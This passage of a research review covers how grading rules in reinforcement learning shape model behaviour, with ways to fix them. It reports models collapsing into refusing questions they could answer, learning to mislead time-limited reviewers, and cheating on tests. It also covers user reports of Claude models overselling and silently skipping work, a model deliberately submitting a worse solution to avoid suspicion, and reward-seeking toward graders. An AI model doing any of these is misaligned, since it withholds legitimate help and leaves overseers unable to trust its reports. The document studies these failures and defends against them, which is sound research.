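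The run may also have survived for another reason. An average of 70% probably includes problems that the model nearly always gets right and others that it nearly always gets wrong. The model could keep answering the first kind and decline the second, which the penalty is meant to encourage, without getting any better at mathematics. The paper's lottery reward, which does not reward improvement, could have helped to distinguish between these explanations, but the researchers did not use it for declined answers.

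They did use it on a logic task, where the evidence for the race is much stronger. The model had to say whether a statement followed from a set of rules. When the statement didn't follow, the model could falsely claim that it did and receive a reward of 0.6 without proof, or say that it didn't and receive 0.737 if a checker accepted the supporting work. At first the checker accepted 77% of this work, so the honest answer received an average reward of 0.567, slightly less than the false claim.

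In all four runs with the checker, honesty fell at first and then recovered, and the model ended up giving the honest verdict on 68–85% of these statements. In all four runs with the lottery, that share ended at about 1% or less. The success rate in the checked runs had risen to 86–87%, which made honesty worth about 0.64. By the end, the checker accepted the model's work about 12 percentage points more often than at the start. The paper attributes about 11 of those points to real improvement and one to the model avoiding cases it would have failed.

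A developer could use this by setting generous rewards early in training. When the honest verdict earned a high reward for the first 100 steps and the reward then dropped to the level above, the model stayed 89–99% honest. Models given the lower reward from the start fell to between 6% and 48% before recovering. For declined answers, the equivalent would be to start with a small penalty for mistakes and raise it as the model improves, though the paper tested its schedule only on the logic task.

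### When declining ends learning

A model that has almost stopped answering questions may never start again. Che and colleagues (August 2026) explain why this happens and why the usual safeguard doesn't prevent it. Let σ be the probability that the model answers a question. A small change in its willingness to answer changes σ in proportion to σ(1 − σ), which is 0.25 when σ is 50%, about 0.01 when σ is 1% and 0.00002 when σ is 0.002%. The effect of reward on the model's willingness to answer is multiplied by this factor, so learning to answer again almost stops as answers become rare.

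Many developers add a penalty for moving away from the original model, partly to stop this kind of drift. But its pull toward the original model is multiplied by the same factor as the reward, so both disappear together. The penalty is also too small to prevent the collapse. For a model that originally answered 88% of questions, the penalty for never answering is log(1/0.12), or about 2.1, which developers typically multiply by about 0.01.

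A model that judged each question separately would keep answering the ones it knew, because those answers would still be rewarded on average. But the same internal settings may control its willingness to answer every question. Che and colleagues simulate such a model, which is right 90% of the time on half of its questions and 20% of the time on the other half. With a penalty of 4.5 for a wrong answer, answering an easy question scores 0.45 on average and answering a hard one scores −3.4. The average loss on a hard question is more than seven times the average gain on an easy one, so the model becomes less willing to answer both.

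Their simulated model eventually stopped answering questions altogether, although under the most favourable conditions the best policy would have answered 47% of them. Its average reward rose steadily from well below zero towards zero, so a developer watching the reward would have seen only improvement. With a penalty of 1, answering an easy question earns 0.8 and answering a hard one loses 0.6, so the average reward for answering is positive and the model does not stop answering.

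The researchers then trained a real 1.5-billion-parameter model on trivia questions and tested it on 500 that it could answer reliably. Within ten updates, its median chance of answering one of these fell from 100% to below 1% in all three runs. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. In a control, they removed the rewards on hard questions and left everything else the same, and the median stayed at 100%. This is convincing evidence that the penalties on hard questions made the model stop answering easy ones. Models have also stopped answering in experiments that pair a solver with an auditor.

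A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model shows that the collapse needn't be permanent. The model began by answering only about half of the questions it could get right, and it stopped answering within ten updates. After about 6,000 more updates, which few developers would wait for, it recovered, at least on the questions where answering earned the most reward.

The researchers built their training mixtures so that answering every question would lose points, and they had the model choose between answering and declining with its first token. Models that decline in their own words may behave differently. The mixture is plausible, though, since at least 33 leading models scored below zero on a 2025 test of factual knowledge that uses the +1/0/−1 scheme.

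*Honesty Is a Race* found a model that kept answering under similar conditions, where answering also lost points at first. But it lost only 0.2 points per answer, and practice can improve a model's arithmetic much more easily than it can supply missing facts about the world. The result is consistent with the theory. When the model's answers can change during training, the theory applies only if accuracy stops improving while answering still loses points, or if willingness to answer falls faster than accuracy improves.

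### How the update can change the price

Dividing scores by their spread during the update can change the effect of the penalty a developer sets for wrong answers. When answers are rare, a group of eight may contain one answer and seven refusals. If the answer is right, its score after the division is +2.65. If it is wrong, its score is −2.65, whether the penalty was 1, 4.5 or 9, because a larger penalty also makes the spread larger. Right and wrong answers therefore count equally in such a group, and the break-even accuracy is 50%.

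Che and colleagues describe a question that the model answers correctly 60% of the time. If the penalty for a wrong answer is 4.5, the model should decline. Training pushes it to decline while answers are common, but back towards answering once they are rare. Its answer rate settles at a level that depends on the group size, not the penalty.

This helps explain why TruthRL reduced false answers without making its model refuse everything. Its penalty is already 1, so the distortion has no effect. Its training questions may also have been easy enough, on the whole, that answering brought more reward than declining.

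*DAPO* replaces groups whose answers all get the same score, such as groups made up only of refusals, but this doesn't prevent the collapse either. Che and colleagues prove that the replacement doesn't change the expected gradient from the reward per sampled answer.

Their own remedy is to remove the option to refuse during training. The model must answer every question and state its confidence. It earns a reward for being right plus a quadratic score for its stated confidence, and after training the developer sets how confident it must be for users to see its answer. The reward for being right needs to be the larger part. With the quadratic score alone, a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence earns 0.79 on average, but it could earn 1 by deliberately answering wrong and reporting zero confidence. If being right earns an extra 2 points, the model averages 1.39 when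 it tries to answer correctly, which is more than the 1 it would still get for deliberately failing.

In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this raised the share of questions that cleared the confidence threshold from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. In the 7-billion-parameter model, 98% of questions cleared the threshold and accuracy reached 94%. The method works because every answer is graded, so it can be used only when the grader is able to grade them all.

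### Where obscure answers differ

The experiments with declined answers show that the score for an ungraded output can change a model's behaviour completely within ten updates. But they varied a fixed score for refusals, and none of them discarded the refusals. The length experiments did test discarding, with mixed results. Answers became longer under generous limits, as predicted, but shorter under a tight one, and both changes have other plausible causes.

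Overlong answers and refusals were also common in some of these models before training began, so training had plenty of examples to reinforce. Unreadable proofs may be much rarer.

A program can also recognise an overlong answer by counting tokens, and a refusal by its wording. The developer can then set a penalty for either and adjust it when the model goes too far, as *DAPO* did with its length penalty. Obscure writing has no such marker, and an overseer who can't follow a proof may not know whether the writing is bad or the mathematics is deep. A penalty for bad writing would therefore also fall on deep mathematics.

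Researchers can find out what the missing grades would have been by making a model answer questions it declined, as Che and colleagues did, or by letting a cut-off answer continue. These grades would allow a much better test of the effects of discarding than average length does. If discarding protects bad answers from penalties, the growth in length should be concentrated in attempts that would have been wrong even with more room. More room doesn't help when the grader can't follow a proof, so a better reviewer has to supply the missing grade.

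## Human reviewers and work that is hard to check

A person grading a proof can misjudge it without knowing. Because she thinks she has resolved the case, it isn't discarded, and training rewards whatever convinced her. Poor work on hard-to-check tasks could therefore come from missing grades or mistaken ones, and a user who sees only the finished work may not be able to tell which. Researchers have experimental evidence that training on human-like judgments can make a model's mistakes harder to catch. For current models, most of the evidence about hard-to-check work comes from user reports.

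### Reviewers with three minutes

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people could judge the output of two small language models before and after reinforcement learning. One model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Reviewers hired online could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The other model wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems. Students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run it on their own tests.

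The researchers already knew the right verdicts, because readers without a time limit had settled the questions about the passages and each programming problem came with about 34 tests. But they didn't use these verdicts as the reward in the main experiment. For the reading task, they tried one reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and another trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where the public compares chatbots' answers. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. A pilot study had shown that reviewers mostly relied on two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

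| Task and reward | Reviewers' error rate, before → after | Share of wrong answers they accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Reviewers approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' answers after training, although the models had hardly improved at the tasks. With the first reward, reviewers ended up less accurate than chance.

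A control experiment suggests that the flawed rewards were the cause. When Wen and colleagues trained models on the true verdicts instead, the models got better at the tasks and their wrong answers misled reviewers far less often. Students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so reduced effort doesn't explain why nine of the ten made more mistakes.

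The reading task was very hard for its reviewers, though. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words, and someone who reads 250 words a minute would read about a fifth of that in three minutes. Reviewers were wrong more than 40% of the time even before training, so they were probably relying more on the model's argument than on the passage. Wen and colleagues point out that people who rate chatbots online often spend even less time, but they didn't test more capable reviewers. Their models were also tiny by current standards, with about 7 billion parameters each. The experiment shows that ordinary training can have this effect, but it doesn't measure how large the effect is in a current model.

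### Messier code

After training, the programming model's incorrect programs had more branching paths and fewer helper functions, the short named pieces that break a program into steps. Students found these programs harder to follow and relied more on running tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test that its reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set.

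A likely explanation for the messy code is that programs which passed the simple tests without solving the problem also tended to be messier, and training made both features more common. It is less likely that the model learned to hide its bugs from readers. The reward came from two automatic tests and nobody read any code during training, so a program couldn't get a higher reward by being unreadable.

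*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* describes this kind of side effect with the Price equation, which comes from population genetics. In its simplest form, the average level of a trait changes in proportion to the covariance between the trait and the reward. If a share p of answers has the trait, and those answers score d points more on average than the others, then

covariance = p(1 − p) × d

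This is 0.25d when half the answers have the trait, about 0.02d when 2% do, and zero when none do. A rare style therefore spreads slowly at first, even if it is well rewarded.

Developers have had some success with predictions like this on real models. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), developers could better predict how a behaviour would change during reinforcement learning by combining how common it was beforehand with its advantage under the reward. In a related formula, reward rises in proportion to the spread of scores within a group of attempts. Fitted on a single training run, the formula predicted the gains in each part of the reward across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79. A developer worried about unreadable proofs could check before training whether such proofs already occur and whether they score above average.

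Wen and colleagues' experiment provides little evidence about discarding. The training scored every answer, and in the human reviews a stated confidence of 50% or less counted as disapproval. The payments also discouraged students from admitting that they couldn't judge a program. A student earned $9 for a verdict that was certain and right, $1 for one that was certain and wrong, and $2 for saying 50%. With no idea whether a program worked, he could expect

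0.5 × $9 + 0.5 × $1 = $5

from pretending to be certain. The researchers acknowledge that this isn't a proper scoring rule and warn against treating the stated confidence as a probability. As a result, the study can't show whether training also increased the number of programs that reviewers couldn't judge, which is what matters most for discarding.

### Training for answers that people can check

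Developers can also reward a model for producing work that is easy to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a large model to solve grade-school mathematics problems and a smaller model to judge the solutions. In one role, the large model had to write correct solutions that the smaller model would accept, and in another, wrong solutions that it would also accept, which gave the smaller model harder practice.

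Training a model only for correct answers could make its solutions harder to follow. When researchers also trained a model to write solutions that were easy to check, people working under a time limit got better at judging the solutions it wrote in the honest role, but it solved fewer problems than a model trained only for correctness.

Such a loss of accuracy is expected, because a correct solution that the checker rejects earns no reward, just as a correct but unresolved case earns none when an overseer counts unresolved cases as failures. The loss may still be worth accepting. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and its user can't spot any of its mistakes, while another is right 80% of the time and its user catches three-quarters of its mistakes. The user accepts a wrong answer 10% of the time with the first model and 5% of the time with the second.

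However, the small model could learn to judge only because the problems had known answers. There is no answer key for proofs that nobody can follow, so a developer would have to hope that a model that learned to write clearly on easier problems would also do so on harder ones.

### What users report about current models

In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* that, in his experience, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often oversold their work, played down problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished. This happened mostly on tasks that were large or difficult, outside ordinary software engineering, or hard to check with a program. When he asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce and extend a published experiment, it often skipped substantial parts without mentioning it.

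Greenblatt also used a second copy of the model as a reviewer. This worked fairly well in simple cases, but in harder ones the reviewer's assessment could have surprisingly little to do with real progress. When the model cheated, it achieved less but its work looked better, and reviewers often missed the cheating unless he told them what kind to look for. These failures also matter for training, because developers increasingly use models as graders.

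These are one experienced user's observations rather than an experiment, and they don't compare models trained in different ways. Greenblatt notes that his use is unusual because he runs agents unsupervised for long periods, on tasks near the limit of what they can do. He had heard that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had these problems to a lesser extent. A commenter on the Redwood Research post reported related behaviour in AI Village, a public project with AI agents, where some agents cheated at a hacking challenge.

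Greenblatt was arguing against a view he considers common among AI company employees, that current models genuinely try to do what they are supposed to. He thinks Anthropic's own reports would lead readers to expect much better behaviour than he saw. Part of the disagreement is about how much the behaviour implies. The LessWrong discussion of *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* includes a list of worse things that current models aren't seen to do, such as strategically undermining their training or covering up their mistakes. According to the list, they generally admit mistakes when asked directly. Greenblatt also found that when he asked whether the model had followed all of its instructions, it typically answered at once that it hadn't.

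People also disagree about whether any model's work is yet impossible for people to check. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay published before Greenblatt's post, argues that no model had reached that point, because a person could still read a transcript of what a model did and judge whether there was a problem. Models have become much more capable since then, but Greenblatt's examples mostly fit this view, because he eventually found out what had gone wrong. For training, though, a case that takes an expert several days to check may in practice count as unresolved.

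Greenblatt expected commercial pressure to fix much of this. He saw about a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks as hard to check as his. But he thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking an answer is almost as hard as producing it.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in May 2026, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues discuss plans to have AI agents do research on making later AI systems safe. Much of that research has no clear criteria for success. They argue that agents could therefore produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if none of them was trying to sabotage the work. This is an argument about what could happen, not a measurement, and it depends on people and models continuing to misjudge such work.

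### Three explanations for poor work

Grading could lead to poor work on hard-to-check tasks in at least three ways. The overseer might discard such work or never assign it, so that training does little to improve it. The overseer might grade it wrongly, so that training improves its appearance instead. Or the model might avoid being judged, for example by writing obscurely when an attempt is going badly. Discarding such attempts would reward the model for avoiding judgment, as the update rule shows.

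| Explanation | What should happen during training | What should happen if the model's beliefs about its grader change |
|---|---|---|
| Missing grades | Quality stays low, and the work gets no more convincing | Nothing much |
| Misled reviewers | Reviewers approve more of the work, but its true quality lags behind | Nothing much, if the model has only learned habits |
| Steering | More work becomes impossible to grade, mainly work that would have scored badly | The model's behaviour changes to suit the new beliefs |

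Low quality on its own doesn't favour any of these, because hard-to-check tasks are often hard to do, and a model that can't do a task will do it badly regardless of its training. Overselling is more informative, because inability alone doesn't make a model claim to have finished.

Researchers can distinguish misled reviewers from missing grades if they know both what reviewers think of the work and how good it is. Wen and colleagues knew both, and their results clearly fit misled reviewers. Greenblatt's overall impression that models were improving faster at seeming useful than at being useful also fits that explanation. He blames most of the problem on how developers grade hard-to-check tasks.

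He also describes a failure that looks more like the result of missing grades. On conceptual and writing tasks, which programs can do little to check, the models seemed barely to try. He suspects that this failure has partly separate causes. A model might behave this way because it rarely received useful grades for such work, or because its reviewers accepted superficial work.

The skipped parts are harder to explain. The model was typically more likely to fail on them, and Greenblatt tentatively guesses that training rewarded leaving them out without saying so. Discarding hard-to-judge cases would reward similar behaviour, since nobody can mark down a section that isn't there. But an overseer who failed to notice the gap would reward it too. Opus 4.5 also often stopped just before it ran out of room, so it may have learned to avoid being cut off, which is a known effect of penalising unfinished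 answers.

The models' readiness to admit unfinished work is some evidence against deliberate concealment. They could still have learned to leave out weak parts habitually, without planning to hide them. Training may also have rewarded honest answers to direct questions without penalising reports that left things out.

### Does training teach models to aim at the grader?

The clearest way to test for steering is to change what a model believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, using the versions of OpenAI's o3 that came to side more with the grader as training went on. They call a model reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

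They made two copies of each version and trained them on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards a certain style of code and that users prefer the opposite. The other learned the reverse. The difference between the two copies' behaviour shows whether the model follows the grader's preferences or the users'. The researchers gave users the opposite preference because a model that learned only about the grader's taste might assume that users shared it and adopt the style to please them.

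Another version of the test was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't complete its task without the tool. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* gives the share of attempts in which it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
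|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version had broken its promise at close to the 87% rate even before it read any of the documents, so most of the difference came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty. A second test of honesty gave a similar result. The change during training also seems specific to graders, since the model's preference changed comparatively little when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law.

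To check the method, the researchers trained three models to please users, graders or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please. They also tried the method on a model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests. The two copies of that model differed by 86 percentage points in how often they used one style of code, compared with 33 points for the copies of the original model.

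This is strong experimental evidence that a model's behaviour can come to depend on its beliefs about a grader, but it is less clear how common this is. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatic grading, and did not find the effect. This was a small project for a training course, and Olmo 3's training may have differed from o3's in ways that matter. Still, the result suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model reward-seeking.

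The variety of training tasks might explain some of the difference. A habit that suits one kind of task may fail on another, whereas working out what the grader rewards can help with all of them. *Physics of RL* presents a simple mathematical model in which reward-seeking can become dominant even if it is very rare at first, if the training is varied enough. The rarer it is at first, the more variety it needs. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a more general framework for measuring which pressures spread a trait during training.

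Good habits can also carry over to many tasks. OpenAI added a small amount of training on beneficial traits to an otherwise fairly standard mixture, and reports that the model's behaviour also improved on tasks outside that data. So training on hard-to-check work doesn't have to be perfect if good habits from other tasks carry over to it.

None of these experiments shows a model making its work harder to grade to avoid a bad score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* cites the nearest case, from Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model. A model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". It was adjusting its work to suit an imagined reviewer, but this is a single incident, and the solution wasn't hard to grade.

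A reward-seeking model won't necessarily try to avoid being judged. It would have a reason to write its weak proofs obscurely if it believed that the grader discarded obscure proofs, but not if it believed that the grader marked them wrong.

Højmark and colleagues' method could test this directly. One copy of a model would read documents describing a grader that discards proofs it can't follow, and another would read about a grader that marks them wrong. If the first copy wrote more obscurely, and did so mainly on problems it usually got wrong, that would be good evidence of steering. If both copies wrote equally obscurely, habits from earlier training would be a better explanation. The researchers would need problems with known answers, or reviewers able to follow the obscure proofs, to tell which proofs were wrong.

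## Reviewing some unresolved cases at random

An overseer who can't grade a proof may know someone who can. Sending every unresolved case to this better judge would usually cost too much, but the overseer can send a few chosen at random. Every case then has some chance of being graded, as the full-support theorem requires, and the overseer knows that chance because he set it.

One model makes four in five of its doubtful attempts ungradable. Out of 1,000 attempts, the overseer can grade 600 and finds 480 of them right. If he discards the other 400, the model scores 0.80. If he instead sends one in ten of them for review, the judge sees about 40 and finds about 12 right. Each reviewed attempt counts as ten, so the score is (480 + 10 × 12)/1,000 = 0.60. This is the model's true accuracy, so making doubtful attempts ungradable no longer raises its score.

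### An auditor, a judge and a lottery

Agarwal and colleagues propose a version for training in which an auditor model screens answers for a judge that takes more resources to use. The solver submits an answer or declines, and the auditor flags answers that seem wrong. Every flagged answer goes to the judge, and each unflagged answer goes with probability ρ. The random draw happens after the answer and the flag are final, and neither the solver nor the auditor sees the result. Even if the auditor never flags anything, the judge still reviews a share ρ of the solver's errors.

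When the judge rejects an answer that the auditor didn't flag, both models can lose reward. Without this penalty, an auditor could do well by flagging nothing. An auditor that flags only answers it believes are wrong won't flag one it can't follow, so random review is the main check on obscure answers.

The judged answers are not a fair sample, since they include every flagged answer but only a few of the others. To estimate how well the system is doing, Agarwal and colleagues weight each verdict by one over its chance of being available:

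estimate = (1/n) × Σ Sᵢ × g(Fᵢ, Zᵢ) / π(Fᵢ)

Here n is the number of submitted answers, and Sᵢ is 1 if the judge saw answer i and 0 otherwise. Fᵢ is the auditor's flag, Zᵢ is the judge's verdict, and g is the value the developer assigns to each combination of flag and verdict. The chance π that the judge sees an answer is 1 if the answer is flagged and ρ if it is not. The average is an unbiased estimate of the value as the judge measures it, which can differ from the true value when the judge makes mistakes. In the example above, a judge who passes 10% of wrong attempts and rejects 10% of right ones would pass about 13.6 of the 40, and the estimate would be 0.616 instead of 0.60.

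### What deters a wrong answer

The solver's deterrence margin is the difference between what it can expect from a right answer and from a wrong one. If the solver makes no accidental errors, the formula is

margin = (r_A − r_M) × (q_M × κ_tp − q_A × κ_fp) − Ω

The solver receives r_M if the judge rejects its answer and r_A otherwise, so r_A − r_M is the penalty gap. The judge sees a share q_M of wrong answers and q_A of right ones. Of the answers it sees, it rejects a share κ_tp of the wrong ones and κ_fp of the right ones. Ω is whatever else the solver gains from a wrong answer, for instance because a persuasive mistake scores well on another part of the reward.

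Suppose the auditor flags 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, and ρ is 0.1. The judge then reviews 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 64% of wrong answers and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19% of right ones. If the judge rejects 90% of the wrong answers it reviews and 10% of the right ones, the penalty gap the solver faces is 0.64 × 0.9 − 0.19 × 0.1 = 0.557 of the full gap.

| What the auditor flags | Share of the penalty gap felt, with ρ = 0.1 | Without random review |
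|---|---|---|
| 60% of wrong answers, 10% of right ones | 0.557 | 0.53 |
| Nothing | 0.08 | 0 |
| Every right answer and no wrong one | −0.01 | −0.10 |

Random review adds almost nothing to deterrence when the auditor is good, and it protects only weakly against a bad one. If Ω is 0.5, a penalty gap of 0.9 is enough to deter wrong answers when the auditor works, but the gap must exceed 6.25 when the auditor flags nothing. No penalty deters wrong answers with the perverse auditor in the last row.

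Random review gives little protection because unjudged answers count as passes. A wrong answer that the auditor doesn't flag still gets the full reward 91% of the time. Dividing the penalty by the chance of review would fix this. The expected difference in reward between right and wrong answers would then be 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 of the full difference, whatever the auditor flagged, provided the judge was equally accurate on flagged and unflagged answers. Agarwal and colleagues use this kind of weighting only to estimate the system's value, not to reward individual answers.

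Raising the penalty helps less if the auditor alone decides what the judge sees. In a simpler game without random review, Agarwal and colleagues find that doubling the penalty gap halves the rate of auditing in equilibrium and leaves the share of good answers unchanged. If wrong answers became rarer, auditing would not be worth the effort, so the auditor would audit less until cheating became worthwhile again. They cite laboratory experiments in which people inspected less when penalties rose, although offenders responded to the penalties more than the theory predicts. A fixed ρ sets a minimum rate of review.

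### What the experiments covered

Agarwal and colleagues did not test this protocol. They trained a solver and an auditor, each with 7 billion parameters, on programming problems with known tests. The solver wrote a program or declined, and the auditor wrote one test that it expected the program to fail, or declined. After each round of training, a controller chose one of eight sets of rewards for the two models, favouring those that had recently worked well.

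The share of the solver's outputs that were wrong programs fell from 61.9% to 28.6%, which is 52% lower than the best comparison run's final share of 59.8%. On a separate set of 400 problems, the share was 56.8%, compared with 84.0% for a run with simple fixed rewards.

Part of this improvement came from declining more often, and on the separate problems the solver got fewer right overall than the one trained with fixed rewards. It did tend to decline problems it would have failed. When the researchers forced it to answer, its programs failed on 86% of the validation problems it had declined, compared with 58% of all validation problems. But the researchers trained each variant only once, so chance could account for some of the difference between runs.

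One comparison run shows the failure that random review should prevent. With a fixed set of default rewards, the auditor declined more often as right programs became common, and partway through training it was declining 99.7% of the time. Those rewards gave it a little for staying silent about a right program and did not penalize it for staying silent about a wrong one, even though the training system could already identify the wrong programs. Random review would make such a penalty possible where nobody knows the answers in advance.

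Another run trained the solver alone and rewarded it with 0.1 for declining, 1 for a right program and 0 for a wrong one. By the end, it declined 97.5% of the validation problems and all 400 of the separate ones. With these rewards, answering should earn more on average than declining whenever accuracy is above 10%. A likely cause is that the scores were divided by their spread, which makes one refusal among seven wrong programs count as much as one right program among seven wrong ones.

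### Errors that the overseer has accepted

Random review can also cover answers that the overseer believes he has graded. Moya and colleagues show why nothing else in the training record will reliably expose his mistakes. If a checker accepts 100 answers, it gives the same rewards whether all 100 are right or 40 are wrong, so training makes the same updates and leaves the same logs. An alarm based on those logs would go off in both cases or in neither.

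Knowing that some accepted answers are wrong doesn't help much. For any way of labelling the accepted answers right or wrong, the opposite labelling fits the record equally well, so a method that makes errors rarer under one labelling makes right answers rarer under the other. Neither more data from the same checker nor a penalty for moving away from the original model changes this.

These results are worst-case because they allow every labelling that agrees with the checker. In practice, someone who understands the task can rule out many of those labellings. For example, a reader who notices that a program has rewritten its own tests has reason to be suspicious even without an audit.

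An audit reveals whether one accepted answer is right, which rules out some labellings. Moya and colleagues audit accepted answers at random, weight each error they find by the inverse of the audit probability, and push the model away from such errors. They also adjust this push so that, to a first approximation, it doesn't slow the growth in accepted answers. If accepted answers keep increasing while errors fall, right answers must be increasing.

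The test used a model with half a billion parameters, which had to replace six digits according to a rule, giving a 12-digit result. The checker tested only the last two digits. Every prompt included a hint in which only the last two digits were correct, so the model could pass the check by copying the hint.

| Training | Answers accepted | Answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% |
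| Checker alone | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| Checker, with every accepted answer audited | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| Checker, with a quarter of accepted answers audited | 99.5% | 95.2% |

The method in the last row used about 72 audits per run, compared with 293 for full auditing. The figures are averages over five runs. A version without the adjustment for acceptance did about as well in the end, so most of the benefit seems to come from the audits.

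The task favored random audits, though. Before reinforcement learning, 39% of the model's answers were errors that the checker accepted, so even a few audits would find plenty, but 72 audits would almost certainly miss an error that occurs once in 10,000 answers. The audits were also never wrong, and anyone reading a long proof would struggle to be that accurate.

### Where to spend a limited budget

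Random choice may not be the best way to use a limited number of reviews. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of choosing which attempts to review. They started with models that cheated on about a quarter of their programming or arithmetic attempts, and ran a strong check on roughly a third of the attempts that a weak check had passed.

On the programming problems, an attempt that passed the weak check scored 3.5, an honest failure scored 0.5, and an attempt caught cheating scored −2.5. Auditing single attempts at random left the models cheating on 46–56% of attempts at the end of training because, as in the deterrence formula, every unaudited cheat kept its passing score. With a one-in-three chance of an audit, cheating scores about 0.67 × 3.5 + 0.33 × (−2.5) = 1.5 on average, well above the 0.5 for an honest failure.

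Li and colleagues reduced cheating to close to zero within about ten updates by first auditing the problems on which the fewest attempts had passed. This took about half as many audits as choosing at random with the same penalty. A cheating attempt gains most when most other attempts at the same problem fail, because its score is then furthest above the baseline. When every attempt at a problem passes, none of them is reinforced, so auditing them gains little.

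Dividing the penalty by the chance of an audit, the theoretically correct remedy, reduced cheating in the arithmetic task, but the models were 6.1 to 11.8 percentage points less accurate on new problems than those trained with targeted audits. Another weighted method, which matches a full audit on average, lost 8.0 to 11.5 points. A full audit came within about two points of the targeted method, so the weighted methods' objective was not the problem. Li and colleagues attribute the losses to the randomness of the weighted updates and the way the audits were spread across problems.

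Dividing scores by their spread makes this worse. Take a group of eight attempts in which four cheat and four fail honestly, and each cheat has a 28% chance of being audited. In about 27% of such groups, no cheat is audited and all four keep their advantage. An audited cheat receives a weighted penalty of −5.94, but the penalty also widens the spread, which limits how far that attempt's divided score can fall and leaves the unaudited cheats above average. Across many such groups, the average push for or against cheating is close to zero, whereas a full audit would push strongly against it.

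For training updates, targeted audits look better than purely random ones. But they give a poor estimate of how often a model cheats, because they mostly skip the problems where nearly every attempt passes. A developer could spend most of the audit budget on targeted audits and keep a small random sample for measurement. This advice applies to attempts that a weak check has passed. Unresolved attempts have no weak grade to guide the targeting, and neither Li and colleagues nor Moya and colleagues sent them for review.

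### Testing the grader before training starts

A developer can also check a grader for flaws before training. Arunkumar and colleagues asked models to explain why an access-control system had allowed or blocked a request. A program could identify exactly which features of the request mattered, so the researchers knew the true score of every explanation. They built flawed graders and tested each on prepared explanations of known quality.

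One measure was how often a grader preferred the worse of two explanations. Another was whether it scored explanations too high or too low on average. Together with a short trial run to see how often all attempts got the same score, these predicted what kind of failure training would produce:

- A grader that ignored irrelevant reasons preferred the worse explanation 21% of the time and scored too generously. Models learned to pad, in one case citing eight features where three mattered.
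- A grader that checked only the decision did no better than a coin toss. Almost every attempt soon got full marks, and 137 of 150 updates taught the model nothing.
- A language model acting as judge preferred the worse explanation 9% of the time and scored slightly too low. Training with it did no measurable harm.

At the same rate of wrong preferences, generous graders did more damage than harsh ones, about 2.3 times as much in the main experiments. Generous graders also did more damage when the researchers repeated the work with other software and another model, but the amount of damage varied widely, and the researchers could not explain why. They advise erring on the harsh side when forced to choose.

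The same test would work for rules about unresolved cases. A developer could collect answers of known quality, including some that the overseer can't follow, and see how each rule ranks them. In the sound-and-doubtful example, discarding implicitly gives an obscure wrong answer 0.80 and a clear wrong answer 0, although they are equally bad. But the test covers only the answers the developer thought to include, and training may produce other kinds of obscurity.

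### Reading silence as bad news

Economists have a well-known argument for erring on the harsh side, which here means counting unresolved cases as failures. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, considers a salesman who may hide facts about a product but may not lie about them. If disclosure costs nothing and the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back, the buyer should assume the missing facts are very unfavourable. The salesman's best response is then to disclose everything. Sanford Grossman made a similar argument the same year in a paper on warranties.

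Suppose ten sellers have products worth $10, $20 and so on up to $100. If buyers pay the average of $55 for a product whose seller says nothing, everyone with a product worth $60 or more will prove its value. The remaining products are then worth only $30 on average, so the sellers at $40 and $50 prove their products' value too. The average falls to $20, then to $15, until only the seller of the $10 product says nothing.

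Discarding reverses this process, because it assigns a silent seller's product the average value of the products whose sellers speak. When that average is $55, the five sellers with the cheapest products would rather keep quiet. The average among the rest is then $80, so the sellers at $60 and $70 go quiet too, and eventually only the seller of the $100 product is willing to prove anything.

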